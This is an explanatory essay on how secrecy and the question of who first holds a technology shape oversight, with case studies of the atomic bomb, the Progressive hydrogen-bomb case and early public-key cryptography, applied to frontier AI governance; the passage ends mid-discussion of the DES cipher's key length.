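# Where advanced AI capabilities first appear and what that means for oversight

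## Spin-off, spin-in and the questions to ask about oversight

Some technologies exist for months or years before the public knows about them. In the twentieth century, governments often had such technologies first, and often kept them within the parts of government that worked in secret. The US Army, for example, ran the project that built the atomic bomb. By contrast, a handful of companies build frontier AI models, the systems at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, largely with private money. The companies' own staff use the models first, and governments ask for access.

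Who can supervise a technology depends partly on who holds it first. A government can hide a weapon from most of its own legislature, and a company can hide a product from the government, but different laws apply in each case and different people might object. Economists and defense analysts have for decades studied how technology moves between military and civilian use. Most of them wanted to know whether this movement was good for growth, and much of the vocabulary comes from that debate.

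### Spin-off, spin-in and dual use

A spin-off is a technology that the military develops or pays for and that later passes into civilian use. The standard example is the microwave oven, which Raytheon, a maker of military radar, sold as the Radarange. Branscomb (1991) points out in *America's Emerging Technology Policy* that the trade name reveals the oven's origin.

In the reverse process, spin-in (some authors call it spin-on), the military adopts a civilian technology. A 2016 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* offers American radar in the Second World War as an example. The United States had passed up early chances to lead in radar after the First World War, yet by 1942 it was at the front of the field, largely because of what civilian industry already knew. American radar also drew on a foreign government's secrets. Bonvillian, in *The Connected Science Model for Innovation*,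 recounts that in 1940 the British gave a suitcase of microwave radar secrets to Alfred Loomis, a financier who did physics in his own private laboratory, because the American military had shown no interest. Radar technology later returned to civilian use in the microwave oven.

Dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses. For example, the same satellite positioning (GPS) signals guide missiles and delivery vans. In 1992, the US Congress wrote a broad definition into law, covering anything "capable of meeting requirements for military and non-military application". Bailey, a US Air Force colonel, notes in *Dual Use Technology* (1993) that such a definition leaves the timing open, since either side may develop the technology first or both may develop it together. Calling AI "dual-use" therefore doesn't indicate which side had it first.

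### Four meanings of "first"

When people say that the military or a company had something first, they may mean that it discovered the thing, paid for it, used it, or knew before others that somebody had succeeded. Often no single organization was first in all four senses. The Pentagon paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while university researchers built much of it. The military also funded the start of GPS in the 1960s, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the armed forces could afford to use it for jobs such as tracking their own units only after consumer manufacturers had adopted it and brought costs down.

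Knowing that others have succeeded is the least obvious of the four, and it matters a good deal for AI. Loomis had not invented microwave radar, but when he opened the British suitcase he learned that it worked and grasped at once what it meant for air warfare. Within two weeks he had set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop it. A rival that hears of a success learns which line of research is worth funding, even without the blueprints. A government gains this kind of knowledge when a company tells it about an unreleased model, though it did not make the model and may have no right to use it or stop it.

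Lead time is the interval between the first holder learning that a capability works and the public learning of it. It may begin well before anyone uses the capability, and it does not end when the holder tells a government in confidence. Lead times can be measured only for secrets that have come out, so the historical cases are a biased sample, weighted toward secrets that were hard to keep or that somebody chose to release.

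### When military research helps civilians

For some decades after 1945, US policy largely took spin-off for granted, although Branscomb, a science-policy scholar at Harvard, wrote that it had never been automatic or free. He described two assumptions behind the policy: that basic research flows down a "pipeline" into products, and that technology built for government missions would move into industry on its own at no extra cost. The second was politically attractive because it let a government claim the benefits of an industrial policy without choosing which firms to favor. Most of the successful spin-offs came soon after the war, when military research and development (R&D) was far larger than commercial R&D. The US military's share of all R&D, public and private, in the OECD countries (mostly rich market economies) was still a third in 1960 but had fallen to a seventh by 1991.

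Branscomb, Carter and colleagues (1992), in *Beyond Spinoff*, made the case at book length. In the description that the bookseller Menrva Books carries, they judge spin-off to be at best a "weak and expensive substitute" for supporting commercial technology directly. (One of them, Ash Carter, later became Secretary of Defense, and in 2015 he was at Stanford courting Silicon Valley firms.)

Obstacles other than secrecy can keep military technology from reaching civilian use. Bailey found that little of it did so without substantial human effort, and that patent rules had discouraged that effort. Before 1980 the government owned the inventions it funded and would license them to anyone. No firm could get an exclusive right, so some inventions went unused because nobody would risk the cost of turning them into products.

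Specialized requirements are a second obstacle. *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) examined a large sample of military patents filed between 2002 and 2012 and counted a patent as dual-use if a later civilian patent cited it. Patents with a broader technical scope, more inventors and protection in more countries were more likely to be dual-use. The field that includes weapons and ammunition had one of the lowest dual-use rates and one of the longest waits for a civilian citation. The overall rate also fell over the decade. The paper's review of earlier work offers some reasons: military projects are tailored to a mission, comparatively little of their funding goes to basic research, and firms such as Boeing have kept their military and civilian divisions apart, partly for accounting reasons. The paper gives early US defense spending on software as a counterexample,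 because much of it went to general research and training at universities and a civilian industry grew out of it.

There is evidence on the other side. *Guns and Butter* (2014), from the Washington think tank ITIF, summarizes a study by the economist Mirko Draca, who found that a dollar of military sales was associated with about twice as many patents as a dollar of civilian sales, and with twice the effect on R&D. This is strong evidence that military demand spurs invention, but weaker evidence of spin-off, because the study counts the selling firms' patents, and the patented inventions may never be used outside defense.

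Secrecy is the obstacle that matters most for oversight and the hardest to study. Caviggioli and colleagues concede that sensitive inventions may never appear in patent records, or may appear only at the end of their useful lives, so the best data mostly omit secret cases. The theory is clearer. *Quandaries in the economics of dual technologies* (Cowan and Foray, 1995) is the usual reference for treating dual use as a spillover of knowledge, in which defense research produces knowledge the rest of the economy can build on, even if the device stays in military use. If spillovers depend mainly on shared knowledge, then classification blocks the main channel, because it legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know.

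Stowsky (2004), in *Secrets to Shield or Share?*, extended the problem to digital technology. In an earlier version, which SSTI's *Secrets or Shields to Share* summarizes, he argued that a country gains more security by sharing information about digital dual-use technology than by shielding it. He argued that shielding makes domestic firms lose their commercial lead and leaves the country and its allies less safe. The obvious objection is that adversaries can use the shared information too. Reuven (2023), in *The Shift in Technological Innovation from the Defense Sector*, says defense ministries long kept their research in-house partly because they feared that an enemy could buy the same civilian technology and study its weak points. Which side is right probably depends on the technology. Sharing looks best where civilian firms are moving faster than any single military could and worst where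 one published result would give an enemy a working weapon, and frontier AI may fit both descriptions.

Combining commercial and military purposes in one program does not settle the matter either. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration's Technology Reinvestment Project was supposed to develop commercial technologies that the military also needed. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the project to illustrate how political pressure lets defense needs displace commercial ones.

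### Who pays for research now

The federal share of US R&D funding has fallen a long way since the 1960s. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2022) puts its peak in 1964, at about two-thirds. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), from the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), gives the latest official count and estimates for 2024.

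| Year | Federal share of US R&D | Business share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 | 66.8% | 30.8% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2000 | 25.1% | 69.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2010 | 31.1% | 61.0% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2020 | 19.5% | 73.1% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2024 (estimate) | about 19% | about 75% | NCSES |

The table mainly reflects faster growth in business R&D, not a government retreat. Federal spending grew from $78 billion in 1964 to $148 billion in 2024, in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES, but business spending grew much faster. Federal spending did shrink relative to the economy, from 1.86% of gross domestic product to 0.63%. Reuven's account is roughly one of retreat, in which defense led until the end of the Cold War, budgets fell in the 1990s, and civilians took over. Federal R&D did fall by 16% in constant dollars between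 1987 and 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service, but business had already overtaken the federal government in the 1980s, according to NSF's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise*.

Federal R&D money also pays for medicine, energy and space, so these numbers don't measure military funding alone. The government's past dominance is easy to exaggerate. Its postwar share of the world's R&D funding was at most about 46%, although the U.S. Naval Institute article puts it at more than half through the mid-1980s. The United States as a whole funded 69% of the world's R&D at its postwar peak, and the federal share of US R&D spending never passed 66.8% in the official series.

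Industry's share is even larger in AI. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models in 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, or 91.6%, and academia produced one; most of the rest were collaborations between the two. US businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to NCSES's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World*. That is about a third of what the federal government committed to all R&D in the following fiscal year. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, at 40% of the total.

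The count of models comes from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, and that list would not include a model known only inside a classified laboratory. So the 91.6% is a share of the models that outsiders know about. It is good evidence of where open AI research happens, but weaker evidence that no agency has built something in secret.

Kim (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* that a state with no part in building a technology loses influence over it and knowledge of where it is going. Federal agencies knew what was coming with the early internet because they were funding and specifying it. With frontier models, they have to find out from the companies, which do not fully understand what their own systems can do.

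### Oversight and transparency

Oversight is the power of a body other than the developer or user to learn what is being done, judge it, and have it changed or stopped. Transparency means that information is available to people outside the developer and its overseers, including the public.

Oversight and transparency can each exist without the other. A committee of legislators with security clearances can question an intelligence agency behind closed doors and cut off a program's money without the public hearing of it. A company can also publish a frank account of its model's dangers in a country where no official has the authority to delay the release. Readers then know a good deal, but all anyone can do is complain or stop buying.

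Transparency makes oversight easier because more people might notice a problem. In 2025 the most capable models were the least transparent, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. Stanford HAI notes that such gaps limit what outside researchers can audit.

Secret oversight can also fail because the overseer prefers not to look. *Secret Innovation*, a 2024 article in the journal *International Organization*, models a manager and a researcher inside a secret agency. The manager may choose not to monitor the researcher even when monitoring costs nothing and works perfectly, because a manager who looks will find something unsavory and have to shut the project down. A manager who stays ignorant bears only a small share of the costs and still benefits if the research shows promise. The article illustrates this with two early Cold War programs, the CIA's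 attempt at mind control (MKULTRA) and the first reconnaissance satellites (CORONA). Two cases cannot establish how common the pattern is, but a government that hopes to use a company's newest AI model for its own intelligence work is in a similar position to the manager.

Several kinds of overseer might act on a new technology, and they need different things.

| Overseer | To find out | To act |
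| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislators | A duty on the agency or company to report, and staff with the clearance and training to follow the report | Control of a budget, or the votes for a new law |
| Courts | Someone with legal standing who sues, or a prosecutor who brings charges | Evidence that a judge may see, and a law that applies |
| Regulators | A statute that covers the product and compels disclosure | Authority to fine, delay or forbid |
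| Inspectors | A right to enter, read files and question staff | A superior or legislature that has to answer their findings |
| Outside evaluators | Working access to the system, early enough to matter | Freedom to publish, or an agreement that ties release to their verdict |
| Employees | Very little, since some of them already know | A lawful channel to someone with power, and protection from retaliation |
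| Press | A source or a document | Freedom to publish, and then somebody else with the power to intervene |

Classification affects these forms of oversight unevenly. It excludes the press and most outside evaluators, and it can keep evidence from a court. An employee who leaks classified information risks prison, whereas one who leaks a company's plans more often risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Legislators and inspectors with clearances can still do their work, but only if someone tells them where to look.

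Regulators do not have to match the developer's skill. Kim gives genetically modified crops as the precedent. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, without building rival biotechnology programs. That worked because a crop has to be planted and sold before it does much good or harm. But a company can use an AI model internally without selling it to anyone, and a rule that takes effect at the point of sale would miss that use.

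### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a bomb, a cipher and an AI model.

1. Who knew first, and for how long? This gives the lead time. It also separates those who made the discovery from those who paid for it or merely heard that it had worked.
2. Who was told, and by what duty? A statute, a contract and a courtesy call can all put the same facts in front of an official, but the developer can stop making courtesy calls.
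3. Who could intervene? The answer has to name a body with the power to change or stop the work, and a moment at which that body could have used it.
4. What could outsiders verify? A developer's own statement, a test result that others can repeat and an inspector's report deserve different degrees of trust.
5. How did it become public? The holder may have announced it, someone may have leaked it, or other researchers may have found the same thing independently. Sometimes the first public sign is that somebody uses it.

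## The atomic bomb: university physics taken into military secrecy

The US Army built the first atomic bomb, but the physics came from universities and civilian institutes, and much of it was in print before any army took an interest. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that the nucleus had split. This process, called fission, releases a large amount of energy. Hahn and Strassmann published their result, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed it.

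A bomb also needed a reaction that would multiply on its own. This could happen if each split nucleus released two or three neutrons, which could then split further nuclei. At the start of 1939 nobody knew whether splitting a nucleus released these neutrons.

### Physicists try to keep a secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In February 1939, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had already told Szilard that the idea was "nuts."

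In March, Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same, and Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate only among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did the American groups that Szilard's circle approached.

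Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would honor a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He also needed publications to win funding for nuclear power. On April 22 his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government and German scientists to write to their education ministry and War Office, which helped to start official programs on both sides of the coming war.

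Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists continued. When Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee for controls on publication in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and the government did nothing.

Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a suitable material for a reactor. George Pegram of Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold the result. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled all American publication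 in the field.

The carbon result is the best evidence that this secrecy worked. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but withholding this one measurement did leave the German error uncorrected for years.

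### Who knew in Washington

On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on the uranium work. Wallace had known of it since July, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The Army took over the program in 1942 and gave it the cover name Manhattan Engineer District.

The bomb project's best-known security rule was compartmentalization, which gave each person only the information his own task required. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, traces it to the civilian scientists who ran the National Defense Research Committee in 1940 and wanted to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets.

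Congress funded the atomic bomb almost without knowing it. In 1943 a Senate committee investigating waste in war spending, led by Harry Truman, decided to visit the project's plant near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

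Officials had been drawing on money Congress had voted for other Army purposes, and by 1944 they needed more. Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall met with the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and a few other leaders, and Stimson and Bush held a similar meeting with senators. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says seven or eight lawmakers knew about the project. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell his staff where he was going. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and Edmondson found no sign in the floor debates that anyone had asked what the money was for.

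By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people, and some members of Congress had heard rumors of waste and become suspicious. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes the problem from inside the War Department. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, had just asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move more money into the project. He told its members that the Army had spent $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions. They raised no objection.

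Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military spending, was more persistent. He told Patterson he had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know what the project was himself. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he expected would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel eventually toured the Tennessee site with a few colleagues, after Truman, by then president, approved the trip.

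Truman had learned little more than Engel. He became vice president in January 1945, and Roosevelt never told him about the bomb, though Wallace had known from early on. Roosevelt died on April 12. Stimson mentioned the matter to Truman soon afterwards but did not press it until April 24, when he wrote asking to discuss "a highly secret matter" without much further delay (Stimson 1945, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*). The full briefing took place the next day, 103 days before the Army Air Forces destroyed Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had prepared a paper for it estimating that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT (Groves 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Even then Truman did not get a detailed account of how the military would use the weapon, as the historian Alex Wellerstein told Thomas in an interview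 for the American Institute of Physics.

### What Moscow knew

Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British delegation, had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941. In February 1945, while Patterson was considering whether to let Engel see what the Army had paid for roads, Fuchs gave a courier a written account of the plutonium bomb's design. Theodore Hall, a young American at the same laboratory, had begun passing information a few months earlier. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam that July about a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew of the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

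A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing papers on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had classified the field.

Moscow's knowledge of the project does not show that officials could safely have told Congress everything. Officials did not know how much Fuchs had passed on, Germany and Japan had no comparable source, and one spy's success is poor evidence about how well several hundred politicians would have kept the secret. The espionage does show that clearances and compartments failed to stop trusted insiders from leaking, although they were very effective at keeping information from the legislators who funded the project.

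### Was the secrecy worth its cost?

The main argument for wartime secrecy is that Allied leaders feared a German bomb. According to the Department of Energy (2010), an intelligence mission dispelled that fear in 1944. Until then, it was reasonable to hide technical results from the country where fission had been discovered.

Compartmentalization was harder to defend, even as a way of winning the war. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had kept American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could separate enough of the rare form of uranium, U-235, for a bomb. British scientists, who could talk to each other, worked this out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay, the United States would have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. He had fought the rules for years, so he was not a neutral witness. Groves argued that scientists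 who saw the whole project would neglect their own jobs to pursue whatever interested them.

The harm to oversight is easier to establish. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled telling the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that nobody could set up another Manhattan Project in peacetime, because nobody could impose the degree of secrecy "essential to avoid interference" with such a command. On that account, secrecy kept out Congress as well as the enemy. Yet the breakdown Engel requested of the Army's spending on land and housing would have taught a German physicist very little. An angry public debate about a mysterious billion-dollar project might still have revealed its existence to Berlin or Tokyo. A small committee with clearances and a right to answers could have overseen the project without a public debate, and after the war Congress created one.

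### Restricted Data and the Joint Committee

The War Department drafted the first postwar bill, which would have given the military a large say over atomic energy. Scientists from the project's laboratories led the opposition, and the bill failed. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress instead gave control of the field to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could make it in quantity.

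Congress also created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Information ordinarily becomes classified when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, so lawyers call it "born classified". The rule applies to private citizens too, so a physicist working alone could in principle write down an idea that the law forbade him to share. The penalty for violations could be death in serious cases where the offender meant to injure the United States.

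An early draft of the bill would have left basic science free and restricted only technical know-how. One witness told senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and Congress ended up controlling almost everything.

The Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to watch the commission. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either house. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could compel witnesses and documents and hire its own experts, and every bill on atomic energy had to pass through it. Patterson had been able to decline a subcommittee's questions in 1945, but his successors at the commission had a legal duty to answer. The more than 500 other members of Congress still depended on what these eighteen colleagues chose to tell them.

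### One commission that promoted and regulated

By the early 1950s companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but the 1946 Act prevented them. Congress replaced it with *Public Law 703* (1954), the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which introduced construction permits and licenses for private reactors. The new Act also allowed the commission to declassify data that posed no "undue risk", whereas the commission previously had to find that publication would not harm security at all. Atomic energy thus became a spin-off only after Congress changed the law.

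The commission now had to help a nuclear industry grow and also decide whether that industry's reactors were safe. Critics argued that an agency eager to see reactors built would be lenient about their safety. This criticism intensified in the early 1970s, when public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop an overheating reactor core from melting, revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted its safety rules.

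In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and transferred its functions, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and weapons and reactor development went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The Joint Committee had a similar conflict. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* credits the committee with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy, which is at odds with neutral inspection. An overseer with a right to full information may still not use it skeptically. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

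### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 a magazine tested whether the government could still keep such secrets from people who had never worked for it. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. In such a bomb, a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion reaction. American designers had found the method in 1951, and it was still secret. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) says he started with encyclopedias. Two of the articles were by Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the original design, and the drawings were roughly right even where the captions were misleading. He worked out the rest in a few months.

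*The Progressive*, a small political monthly, asked the Department of Energy to check the facts in the draft. The department replied that much of the draft was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

The two sides disagreed about what counts as a disclosure. The magazine argued that Morland had used public information and that other countries could do the same. The government argued that scattered facts become a secret when someone puts them together correctly. Bethe supported the government, although in 1950 the commission had made *Scientific American* cut lines from his article on the hydrogen bomb and destroy 3,000 printed copies. In an opinion that appeared in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists for the defense said an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the concept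 from open sources.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government's request to block publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build the bomb in a basement and that a country would need a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could give a medium-sized nation "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly banning it would do repairable damage to press freedom, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

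The ban lasted about six months. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* reports that the government admitted it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as revealing as the article and put them on public library shelves. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer and nuclear hobbyist, wrote a letter about the bomb to a senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the magazine had by then spent $150,000 on lawyers. No higher court decided whether the government may forbid private citizens to publish what they have worked out themselves.

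Morland later pointed out that the five countries that admitted to having hydrogen bombs in 1979 were still the only ones 24 years later, and he concluded that the government's warnings had been wrong. The warnings do look exaggerated, but the list could also have stayed short because materials and industry were the real obstacle. North Korea also announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017. The case is better evidence about secrecy than about proliferation. The design stayed out of public view for 28 years, although a Defense Department task force had concluded in 1970 that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for even five years. Once outsiders could reconstruct the design, an order against one magazine could not stop someone else from publishing it.

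### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who knew first, and for how long?** University physicists did. The lead time from the withheld results of spring 1940 to Hiroshima was a little over five years.
2. **Who was told, and by what duty?** Before 1946 no statute obliged anyone to tell Congress about the bomb. Officials chose a few leaders because they needed money. After 1946 the commission had a legal duty to inform the Joint Committee.
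3. **Who could intervene?** The president could have stopped the work at any time. Congress could have refused funds in 1944 or early 1945, but most of its members didn't know what they were voting for. In June 1945 a group of project scientists sent Stimson the Franck Report, a plea not to use the bomb on Japan, and nobody had to act on it.
4. **What could outsiders verify?** They could check very little, although a government yearbook on minerals for 1943 mentioned research on uranium "as a source of energy". After the war the British physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first test from a photograph in *Life* magazine.
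5. **How did it become public?** The United States used it. Days later the government released an official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which described even the physicists' own censorship of 1940.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The government's control over the bomb depended on a physical bottleneck, though people who propose a Manhattan Project for AI usually have the original's speed and scale in mind. Groves testified in 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the weapon. According to CERN Courier, Szilard and the physicist James Franck had similarly concluded that the ideas would get out, so controlling the bomb meant monitoring fissionable material. That material takes large plants to make, inspectors can count it, and instruments can detect it. Training frontier AI also takes big, conspicuous data centers, but companies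 buy the chips on an open market, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy without anything going missing.

The state was also the only lawful customer for an atomic bomb. A company with a frontier model can sell it to millions of people or use it internally, so a government that declines to buy does not end the project. Officials kept information from Engel, but he had one advantage over a legislator curious about an unreleased AI model today, because the Army was spending public money and eventually had to ask his committee for more.

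## Cryptography from 1970 to 1997: secret agencies ahead of the public

The US government's control of the atomic bomb depended on scarce uranium and plutonium. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, needs no scarce materials, because one mathematician with a pencil can invent a cipher or find the flaw in one. Even so, until the 1970s nearly all serious work on it took place in secret. In the United States this work was done by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes, gathers signals intelligence and protects government communications, and in Britain by its counterpart, GCHQ. University researchers then began to study cryptography openly and rediscovered things that people working in secret already knew. Several of those earlier discoveries have since been made public with their dates, so we can calculate how far ahead the secret work was.

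### How public-key cryptography works

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and the recipient use the same secret key, which somebody has to carry from one to the other before they can write. If 1,000 people all want to write privately to each other, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair.

Public-key cryptography gets rid of the shared secret. Each recipient makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. This requires a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. RSA, the best-known version, uses multiplication, since a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but may need an impractically long time to recover them from the product. Here is RSA with primes far too small to be safe:

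1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, and picks a number that shares no factor with 20, in this case 3. She publishes 33 and 3.
3. She looks for a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21. She keeps 7 secret.
4. The sender's message is the number 4. He calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
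5. The recipient calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which is the message.

An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. To find the 7 he needs the 20, and to find the 20 he needs the factors of 33. Real keys use products hundreds of digits long.

A related method lets two people create a shared secret over an open line. Suppose both know the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16 and sends the remainder on division by 11, which is 5. The first then raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and both get a remainder of 4 when they divide by 11. They can use this result, which they never sent, as the key to an ordinary cipher.

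### Two histories of one idea

James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, began with the armed forces' difficulty in distributing keys. Like everyone else, he assumed that secret messages required a shared secret. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories that described protecting speech by having the recipient add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end, so the sender needed no key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls asking himself in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and proving within minutes that in theory they could.

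Ellis's proof treats a cipher machine as a huge look-up table. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in one public table and sends the result. The sender uses that result to look up his message in a second table and sends back what he finds. The recipient then uses the random number and a third table to recover the message. An eavesdropper may have all three tables, but without the random number he has to search them entry by entry. For a message of about 20 letters, there would be around 2¹⁰⁰ entries, too many to search or even to build the tables. In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (January 1970), Ellis reported that attempts at a practical version had failed, though some had seemed "tantalisingly near to success".

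Ellis considered himself weak at number theory and left the search to colleagues. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, described what is essentially RSA in four short paragraphs dated November 20, using the product of the primes as the public exponent. Two months later Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, proposed a different method based on powers, which he later simplified into the exchange with 2 and 11. He was slow to write up the simpler version because he had come to doubt the whole theory, as Williamson (1976) explained that August in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. He had no proof that the method was secure. He also guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes per exchange.

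By then the idea was public. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public keys at a computing conference, but they had no working method. In November they published the key exchange that Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA in a technical memo in April 1977. After *Scientific American* wrote about it that August, 7,000 people asked MIT for the memo. A journal published their description of RSA in February 1978.

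The NSA recognized at once that the Stanford researchers had found a method that was already classified. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the agency's history center, quotes an internal memo of October 1976 in which Andrew Arenth compared the Stanford work with Williamson's classified paper and concluded that the method was "a 'SECRET' no longer". GCHQ said nothing publicly for another 21 years. By 1982, Diffie had heard rumors of its work. That year he asked Ellis in a Cheltenham pub how he had come to invent the method, and Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it.

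GCHQ began putting the papers online in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. GCHQ had an interest in being believed, and posting the papers online doesn't prove when they were written. But Arenth's memo, from inside another agency, supports GCHQ's claim, and Diffie accepted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier argues that the British missed the significance of their discovery because people securing an army do not face the problems of strangers doing business. He says they never saw it as a way to manage keys. That seems too strong, since Ellis's 1970 report already called sending key settings remotely a "very profitable use". Schneier's argument is stronger for digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. Diffie and Hellman proposed them, and the British had not thought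 of them. Ellis also conceded that GCHQ had not anticipated another public scheme, based on the "knapsack" problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, though the scheme turned out to be weak.

### The Data Encryption Standard and its short key

In 1973 and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified computer data. IBM submitted one that had originated in a bank's request to protect its cash machines. The bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

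Outside researchers could read the whole cipher, but not the reasons for its design. They suspected that the NSA had made the key too short, at 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key would have given an attacker 256 times as many to try. The researchers also suspected that the NSA had hidden a "trap door" in the cipher, a weakness that only the agency could use.

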